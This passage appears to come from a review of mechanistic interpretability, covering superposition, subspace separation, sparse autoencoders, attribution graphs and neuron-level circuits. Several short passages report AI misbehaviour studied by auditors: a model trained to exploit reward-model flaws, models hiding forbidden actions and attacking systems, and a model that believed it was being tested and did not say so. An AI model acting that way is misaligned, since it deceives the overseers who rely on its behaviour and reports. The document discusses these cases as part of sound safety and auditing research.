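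The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every list, so a network with a fixed task may need fewer neurons. One example is the design for detecting all pairs, which always computes the same complete set. Both results still allow a network to compute many more features than it has neurons, and the neurons in such a network cannot be divided into a separate group for each feature.

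It is less clear how often training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to 100 features. Braun and colleagues found that the network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the target accidentally mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. In a cleaner version by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, training with the usual squared error produced a network that handled half the features and ignored the others. When they instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron contributing to ten to twelve features. Whether functions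 share neurons can therefore depend on how training measures error.

### Looking for separate subspaces

If functions can share neurons without interfering, researchers need a way to find the right directions. Saha and colleagues train a map Q that converts a layer's activations h into new coordinates, z = Qh. They divide these coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. They compare three kinds of map:

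- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so the blocks are groups of neurons.
- An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the axes. It can separate a from b in the example with (a + b)/√2.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the space, so it can separate directions that aren't at right angles.

Suppose one neuron holds a + 0.6b and another holds 0.8b. The directions for a and b are about 53 degrees apart, and a rotation can't change that angle. But subtracting 0.75 times the second neuron from the first leaves exactly a. Separating nearly parallel directions takes extreme stretching, which also magnifies noise, so Saha and colleagues limit how much a map may stretch some directions relative to others.

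They tested the maps on the recurrent networks described earlier, with the same two unrelated tasks: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus (Anti) and reporting the stronger of two stimuli (DM1). They trained each map so that a simple readout could do Anti from block A alone and DM1 from block B alone. Then they ran the network on new trials and deleted one block at every time step. The double-dissociation score is

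smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

with negative results counted as zero. In the invented example about arithmetic and grammar, the intended losses were 45 and 40 points and the unintended losses were 2 and 3 points, so the score would be 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37.

| Nonlinearity | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

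In the tanh networks, searching for a better way to assign the neurons raised the score only to 0.08, so a poor choice of neurons doesn't fully explain the failure. The softplus networks separated at every level, possibly because softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU and responds very differently to positive and negative values. Tanh is symmetrical and nearly linear around zero, which makes it easier to store functions in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. The softplus results also show that the search is imperfect. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map can't score lower than the best rotation, but the linear map found in the search scored slightly lower than the rotation.

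A second experiment needed the most flexible map. Ten tanh networks received noisy information about motion and colour, along with a signal for which to report. Groups of neurons and rotations both scored close to zero at every block size tested. Linear maps gave a clear double dissociation:

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
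| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Residual block | 72% | 72% |

There were two possible answers, so without the motion block the networks were practically guessing about motion.

Saha and colleagues then studied pretrained vision and language models. For vision, they redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles, and trained the map to place images with the same content close together in one block and images with the same style close together in the other. For language, they used paraphrases, which share a meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. They tested whether an item's nearest neighbours in each block shared the property that block was meant to capture.

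| | Permutation | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, Swin-Base | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Content, Swin-Base | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Grammar, Pythia 410M | 33% | 85% | 94% |
| Meaning, Pythia 410M | 16% | 67% | 66% |

For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the numbers are ratios, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. Under the linear map, an image's neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style block as in the content block. Most of the other vision models behaved similarly, but the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, showed almost no separation with any map. For Pythia 410M, a small language model, the percentages measure how much less often the match turned up in the wrong block than in the right one, so 0% means no separation. In GPT-2 XL, a larger language model, reordering the neurons gave 0% for both grammar and meaning, while the linear map gave 95% for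 grammar and 79% for meaning. The meaning results are less surprising than the grammar results, because paraphrases often share words.

In comparisons with human brain scans, the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content block better predicted activity in areas that recognise objects.

### What a successful separation proves

Saha and colleagues' controls make it unlikely that the separation is just an artifact of training flexible maps to separate the functions. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In Swin-Base, training on shuffled labels for content and style left the ratios close to 1. The method also failed, as it should have, to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category, since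 knowing the exact content reveals the category.

Some of the method's choices still favor high scores. During training on the cognitive tasks, the researchers kept the version of each map that did best on an approximation of the final score, although they measured the final score on new trials. Some of the vision maps stretched certain directions about ten thousand times as much as others. The size of the scores is therefore less certain than the existence of a separation.

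The recurrent networks are good evidence against the strong form of premise 4, because two unrelated tasks ended up in separable subspaces even though training didn't explicitly reward separation. They also confirm that premise 2 fails in some trained networks as well as in invented examples. But they don't undermine premise 3, because the researchers needed the tasks' correct answers to find the right directions, which the architecture didn't reveal.

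They also had to choose the two functions in advance. Their method can test whether two chosen tasks are separable, but it can't discover what the network's functions are. The tasks they tested often weren't separable. DM1 didn't separate from a version with a delay between the stimuli, or from a version with distracting stimuli to ignore. The best scores for these pairs were about 0.05 in softplus networks and almost zero in tanh networks. All three tasks involve comparing two stimuli, so a programmer would expect one shared comparison function, with memory and attention handled elsewhere. A double dissociation between whole tasks can't reveal a shared function like that, because removing it damages both tasks. Some of the shared computation probably ends up in the residual block, whose removal lowered the motion and colour networks' performance by 15 points on each task.

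The vision and language results are weaker still, because they rest on finding neighbours, not on damaging the model and watching its behaviour change. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for colour. Each explained more than three quarters of the variation, but deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so information can be easy to read from a direction that the network hardly needs. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the vision and language results lack a deletion test, and suggest deleting the content block to see whether a model loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

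Separating two functions perfectly would be little evidence that a whole network can be divided. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, if feature 3 never appears, a linear map can give features 1 and 2 an axis each, and deleting one leaves the other untouched. The same is true of the other two pairs. A researcher who tested one pair at a time would find a perfect separation every time, although no such map can separate all three.

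## Learned features as the parts of a network

Saha and colleagues' maps need functions chosen in advance and can't have more axes than the layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder has neither limit. It is a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Sparse autoencoders have become the main basis for replying to the argument against natural parts. People who give this reply accept that the architecture marks no boundaries, but they hold that training creates parts anyway, as directions in activation space, and that training an autoencoder can find them.

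### How a sparse autoencoder works

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the standard form as an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, f is a list of feature values, most of them zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features. Training minimises

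loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets how strongly. S was originally the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature values. An autoencoder could lower this sum just by shrinking the values and lengthening the feature directions to compensate, so researchers fix the directions at length 1. The L1 penalty also pushes the values of useful features below the level that gives the best reconstruction. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values for each token.

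This example uses a layer with two dimensions and an invented dictionary of three features. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and there are no biases. The activation vector is x = (3.0, 4.2).

```
feature        direction     value before selection
blue           (1.0, 0.0)    1.0·3.0 + 0.0·4.2 = 3.00
square         (0.0, 1.0)    0.0·3.0 + 1.0·4.2 = 4.20
blue square    (0.6, 0.8)    0.6·3.0 + 0.8·4.2 = 5.16
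```

A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 keeps "blue square" and sets the other two features to zero. The decoder returns 5.16·(0.6, 0.8) = (3.10, 4.13), which misses x by (−0.10, 0.07), a squared error of 0.014. The features "blue" and "square" together would rebuild x exactly, but with an L1 penalty the single feature would still have the lower loss. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1·(3.00 + 4.20) = 0.72 for the two features and 0.014 + 0.1·5.16 = 0.53 for the single one. The loss favours short descriptions, even when a longer one is more accurate and arguably more basic.

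Anthropic published the first prominent demonstration, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in 2023. Its researchers rewrote a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer as more than 4,000 features. A single neuron might be active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, whereas there were separate features for things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features much more interpretable than the neurons. The features also did better on an automated test, in which one language model described a feature and another used the description to predict when it would be active. Artificially activating a feature changed the model's text in predictable ways. Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle to understanding large models was "engineering rather than science".

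### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes a layer's activations at one point in the network. It doesn't explain how an MLP block turned one set of activations into the next. A transcoder has the same form but a different target, since it reads the block's input and tries to reproduce the block's output:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec·f + b_dec

The transcoder can then replace the block, which makes the connections between features much easier to trace. The direct link between two features is a virtual weight, like the ones between neurons. If a "Dallas" feature writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a "Texas" feature reads with (0.5, 0.5), the weight is 0.6·0.5 + 0.8·0.5 = 0.7. When "Dallas" has the value 2, it adds 1.4 to the input of "Texas". A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature write to the outputs of all later MLP blocks, so a feature that the model builds up over several layers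 doesn't need a separate copy in each.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For each prompt they studied, they built an attribution graph:

1. Run the prompt and record the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one.
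2. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features, keeping the recorded attention patterns fixed.
3. Add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations, so that the totals match.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and links that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.

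### Dallas, Texas, Austin

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or used a memorised link between the two cities, and the graph contained both routes. In the first, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promoted "say Austin". There were also direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin".

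A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

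They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

The changes in the model's answers are the best evidence here. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which left less room to fit a favorable interpretation to the results. But their interventions hold features in the earlier layers at values that guarantee agreement with the graph, so some of the effects on other features, unlike the changes in the answers, follow from the method itself.

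The experiment is a double dissociation between two intermediate results, the state and the kind of answer wanted. The equivalent in the payroll program would be finding `gross` in memory, changing its value, and watching the pay change to match. That would prove that the program stores gross pay separately, but it wouldn't locate the code for `income_tax` or show that this code is separate from the rest. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues showed that the model has a separable representation of the state on this prompt. They didn't show that the weights that derive Texas from Dallas are separate from those that derive Austin from Texas, or from those that determine verb endings. The same neurons could do all three. The graph is also specific to its prompt, because the attention patterns and error nodes change whenever the prompt does.

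So the argument is wrong to conclude that a dense layer has no representations to isolate, but whether it has machinery to isolate is still an open question. Some of Lindsey and colleagues' other cases come closer to isolating machinery. When the model solved addition problems, one set of features computed the last digit and another estimated the size of the answer, fairly independently. The model also reused some of its addition features in quite different contexts that required a sum, whereas Csordás and colleagues' small network had learned addition twice.

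An auditor who finds a feature for a model's hidden goal hasn't necessarily found everything that serves the goal. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one when they removed the dialogue format. The model had an odd habit of adding a rhyme about the poem it had just written, and suppressing this and related features cut the rate from about 48% to 12%. It also had a habit of recommending chocolate in recipes. Suppressing the features changed that answer too, but most of the push towards chocolate came from pathways that bypassed them.

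These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What the reconstruction misses

Researchers often grade a dictionary by the share of the model's performance it preserves. They replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and compare how much this worsens the model's text prediction with how much replacing the activations with zeros does. On this scale, Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-2 scores 98%.

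That score is less impressive than it looks, because setting a whole layer to zero badly damages the model. Suppose zeroing the layer raises the model's loss from 3 to 13, while the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. The dictionary scores 98%, but a rise of 0.2 could undo a large share of the model's training. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit means inserting several autoencoders at once. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed that comparing with a zeroed layer gives misleadingly high scores. Neel Nanda, who has worked on many of these methods, replied that converting the rise in loss into computation is hard to do properly, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful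 anyway.

Making the dictionary bigger reduces the error slowly. Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 dictionary was 128 times the size of their smallest, and the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 between them. The last doubling reduced it by only 6%. All the dictionaries used between 35 and 44 features per token on average, and using more would remove some of the remaining error.

Error nodes let the totals in an attribution graph add up and show how much of the computation passes through something nobody has explained. But they can't be interpreted, so they don't help much when an auditor needs to understand the unexplained part.

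### Features at several sizes

When researchers train a larger dictionary, some features split. Leask and colleagues describe a case from the 2023 work in which a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three features: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

Splitting isn't much of an objection by itself. Anthropic described the size of the dictionary as a "knob" that varies the resolution, and ordinary software also has parts at several scales. For example, `income_tax` might call one function per tax band. But unlike the small parts of a program, small learned features often don't fit inside the larger ones.

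Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between dictionaries. A feature from a larger dictionary that improves a smaller one's reconstruction carries information the smaller one missed, while a feature that worsens it duplicates information already there. When they compared a dictionary of 1,536 features with one of 768, they found that 657 features in the larger dictionary resembled nothing in the smaller one. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's average error was 3.29 when that feature was active and 2.70 when it wasn't. Some of the smaller dictionary's errors therefore came from missing features rather than from a coarser description of the same parts.

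They also found features that merged several smaller ones, as expected from the toy dictionary, where "blue square" was the better feature to learn. To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It expressed each direction as a combination of about four of 2,304 more basic ones. For a feature representing Albert Einstein, these included directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of the more basic directions, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

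This shows that the larger dictionary's features can be broken down further, but it doesn't show which units the network uses. A direction that can be written as "scientist" plus "German" might still act as a single unit in later layers. The second autoencoder also explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so combining the smaller units only partly reproduces directions such as the one for Einstein.

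Absorption is a more practical problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe how a feature for words starting with L can exist alongside a feature for the word "lion". Because the "lion" feature already covers that word, the general feature may not activate on it. Anyone using the general feature to detect words starting with L would get most cases right but miss some for no visible reason. Such misses would matter a great deal to an auditor watching a feature for deception.

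Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. This is a reasonable way to use a tool, but it means giving up on the idea of a single complete list of parts.

### Different starting points, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the features of the two dictionaries with an algorithm that maximizes average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of at most 46 degrees.

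For an MLP block in Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared between two dictionaries. For a block in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia block, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Many of these looked meaningful. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to the feature paired with it in another dictionary was only 0.10.

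The amount of agreement depends on the method. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement using an L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries reduced it, although one would expect them to agree more if there were a fixed set of features to discover.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the concern that learned features vary between runs. It estimated for each feature how likely a similar one was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Their directions differed between runs but lay in the same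 subspaces, so they weren't random.

On that account, the 70% of features that change between runs matter less than one might expect from their number. The account also implies that in some regions the reproducible part is a subspace, and the individual features inside it are one of many possible sets of axes. A researcher can still use them as coordinates, but should be cautious about treating each one as a distinct part of the network.

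### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature based on text that activated it. The researchers then tested whether a model given only this description could tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

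A random transformer can't have learned any concepts, but its input still has structure. The word "lion" enters as the same vector every time, and random layers may preserve enough of that structure for an autoencoder to find a "lion" feature. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. This supports the explanation and shows that autoencoders do pick up something that training created, but a good description of a feature isn't enough to show that the feature came from training.

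Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary and left the language model alone. They fixed either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them at random values, or allowed the directions to move only a limited distance from a random start. The handicapped dictionaries did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
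|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these "partly random" dictionaries had still learned a good deal. The directions with limited movement could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a long way in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction that turns this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its starting point.

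The other experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tried reconstructed 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, while TopK found 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while getting nearly all the parts wrong, and whether it does can depend on its design.

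*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives and to report how uncertain it is.

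This criticism weakens the Dallas experiment less than it weakens the interpretability scores. A random transformer has not learned any capitals, so nobody could make one switch its answer from Austin to Sacramento. But the last row of the table is reason for caution here too. If partly random dictionaries allow equally precise edits, a successful edit shows that a direction carries the right information, but other directions might have worked equally well.

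### Where directions are the wrong shape

Some representations don't fit on a line. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found a cluster of features in GPT-2 that arranges the days of the week in a circle. If Monday sits at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, so that coordinate alone can't tell them apart. A dictionary can assign one feature to each day, but then moving forward a day looks like seven unrelated links, when on the circle it is the same 51-degree rotation from any day. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) also reports geometric structure behind a counting task. Features can still lead researchers to the shape, since Engels and colleagues found the circle by looking at a cluster of them. The natural part would then be the circle and its plane, with the features as points along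 the circle.

A transcoder can also get the right outputs by the wrong method. Suppose that an MLP block multiplies two inputs, as gated blocks can, and that both inputs are always 0 or 1 in the transcoder's training data. The feature ReLU(a + b − 1) then matches the block in all four cases. Given 2 and 3, however, the block returns 6 and the feature returns 4. Lindsey and colleagues call this mismatch mechanistic unfaithfulness, and warn that chains of several steps in an attribution graph may not exist in the original model. They therefore test the important steps in the original model, as they did with Texas. This works for the steps they test, but those are few compared with the links in a graph. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) objects to extracting hypothesised features while ignoring the original network, and argues for studying the network's neurons directly.

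Attention is a gap of a different kind. Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so the graph for the Dallas prompt can trace what information reached the last token but can't explain why the model looked for it where it did. That choice may be the interesting part of a computation. An attention head makes it by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. A LessWrong user, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes an attempt to replace these with features in GPT-2, along with the vectors that carry the information and the MLP blocks. The attention score between tokens t and s becomes

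score = (b_Q + Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ) · (b_K + Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ) / 8

where the first bracket adds up the features active at t and the second those active at s. Each a is a feature's value, each u its direction and each b a constant. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of features. With 10 to 20 active on each side, that is 100 to 400 pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. The formula is exact about how the replacement works, but someone still has to make sense of all those pairs.

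### Where the programme stands

The two best-known teams working on this no longer treat a complete decomposition as their main goal. Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure more directly.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Other concerns are more urgent. Recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so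 reading what they write reveals less. They have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Because Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency rather than impossibility, the update is weak evidence that networks have no complete set of parts, and better evidence that nobody expects to find one soon.

Autoencoders remain in use. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them a valuable tool and reports a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation. But some of the newer methods don't look for parts at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One copy of a model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the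 vector from that description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't mention it. Auditors can use such descriptions without deciding where one part of the network ends and the next begins. Lindsey reports that tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors Anthropic runs in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main line of defence.

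## Individual neurons as the parts of a network

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. In 2026, several groups argued that this was wrong, or at least not true of current models. If they are right, the architecture already provides a set of parts, because the nonlinearity makes the neurons a privileged basis. Finding these parts would not require training a second network, and using them would introduce no reconstruction error, since the neurons belong to the original network. But a useful part must be largely independent of the rest as well as describable, and the 2026 results give much stronger evidence that neurons are describable than that they are independent.

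### Two hundred neurons for singular and plural

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts come in pairs, such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". In harder prompts, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers used 300 pairs of each type to score every neuron by how much it contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb form. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced all the others with their average values, and tested the modified model on 40 new pairs.

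A good circuit should do the job alone, and the model should fail without it. Arora and colleagues measure the first property as faithfulness and the second as completeness:

faithfulness = (circuit only − nothing) / (full model − nothing)
completeness = (all but the circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the model's preference for the correct form, and "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. Suppose the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing, 4.8 with only the circuit, and 1.2 with everything but the circuit. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95, and completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name.

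Circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both measures and about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. The same neuron at two different tokens counts as two of the 200. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

Earlier studies missed this partly because they usually compared autoencoder features with the output of the MLP block, after the down-projection matrix. For example, a neuron with the value 2 and the output weights (0.5, −1.0, 0.3, 0.8) adds (1.0, −2.0, 0.6, 1.6) to the residual stream, so one active neuron looks like four active units. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 coordinates, and a single neuron can change all of them. Measuring before the down-projection made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

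The rest of the gap came from the scoring method. The usual one, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's value in small steps from its value on the alternative prompt to its value on the original one and averages the gradient along the way. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given prompt. For an input of 2, the Swish function outputs 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, but its slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the slope gives 2.18 and overstates the contribution. RelP freezes the multiplier at 0.88 and gets 1.76. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two numbers. For 3 × 4 = 12, the ordinary calculation credits each factor with the full 12, while RelP credits each with 6. The contributions then add up correctly from layer to layer. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while Integrated Gradients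 took ten as the researchers ran it. They used these approximations only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits in the original model.

So part of the apparent density of MLP blocks came from the method of analysis. But the 200 neurons do a narrow job. The score is the difference between two verb forms, so a neuron that raises "is" and "are" equally doesn't affect it. Like Han and colleagues' score, it can also miss keystone neurons, whose values hardly vary. Attention also has to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. Agreement may also be an unusually concentrated ability, since removing the circuit nearly eliminated the preference for the correct verb form, whereas Han and colleagues' mean ablations did fairly little damage to reasoning.

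Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them, though this doesn't rule out that the same neurons have other functions. Their experiment comes closer to identifying the model's own mechanism than Lindsey and colleagues' version did, because it found neurons in the model itself rather than in a replacement model.

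### The cat, the car and the dogs

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, claims more broadly that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence that led them to give up on neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers took this as a sign of superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article on the dispute, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

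The second example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Checking for such a neuron is a good test, because superposition is only useful if something can recover the stored feature. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

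The alternative explanation, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron first responds to one pattern and during training comes to respond to others that develop from it. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

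This differs from polysemanticity in one important respect. If a network groups things arbitrarily, knowing one of a neuron's functions doesn't help predict the others, whereas a neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" has a history that a researcher can follow. But the label "iy" would still leave out the neuron's other cases, just as absorption makes a learned feature miss words it should cover. Researchers may also find connections too easily, because almost any two things have something in common, especially if a shape as simple as a V counts. Watching a neuron develop during training provides better evidence than examining it only after training, because researchers can check the order of the stages.

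Cammarata's most striking evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that others had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the original result to an architectural fault that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were.

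Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, smaller networks should put more unrelated things on the same neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is the best evidence in the essay because it helps distinguish between the two explanations. However, an image classifier may be an easy case. The standard ImageNet task has 1,000 categories, and InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 channels, enough for about one per category. The smaller versions had less room and were still legible, so the number of channels can't be the whole explanation, but a language model has to represent far more things than an image classifier.

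None of this refutes the toy models of superposition, in which overlap reduces the error when features are sparse and there are too few dimensions to give each its own. Cammarata disputes whether the neurons of real networks are in that situation, and the famous examples no longer show that they are.

### Neuron poles

Cammarata's main estimate for language models, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also cover a few closely related cases. About 7% do two related things, and researchers can't yet explain the other 2–4%.

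A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In a gated MLP block that uses Swish, a neuron's activation is the Swish of one number multiplied by a second number, which can be negative. If the first number is 3, its Swish is 2.86, so a second number of 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and a second number of −2 gives −5.7. The activation multiplies the neuron's output weights, so the two poles push the residual stream in opposite directions, and they may occur on quite different kinds of text.

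Counting poles separately is reasonable, but it gives a higher percentage than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main function and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and those two functions could still differ.

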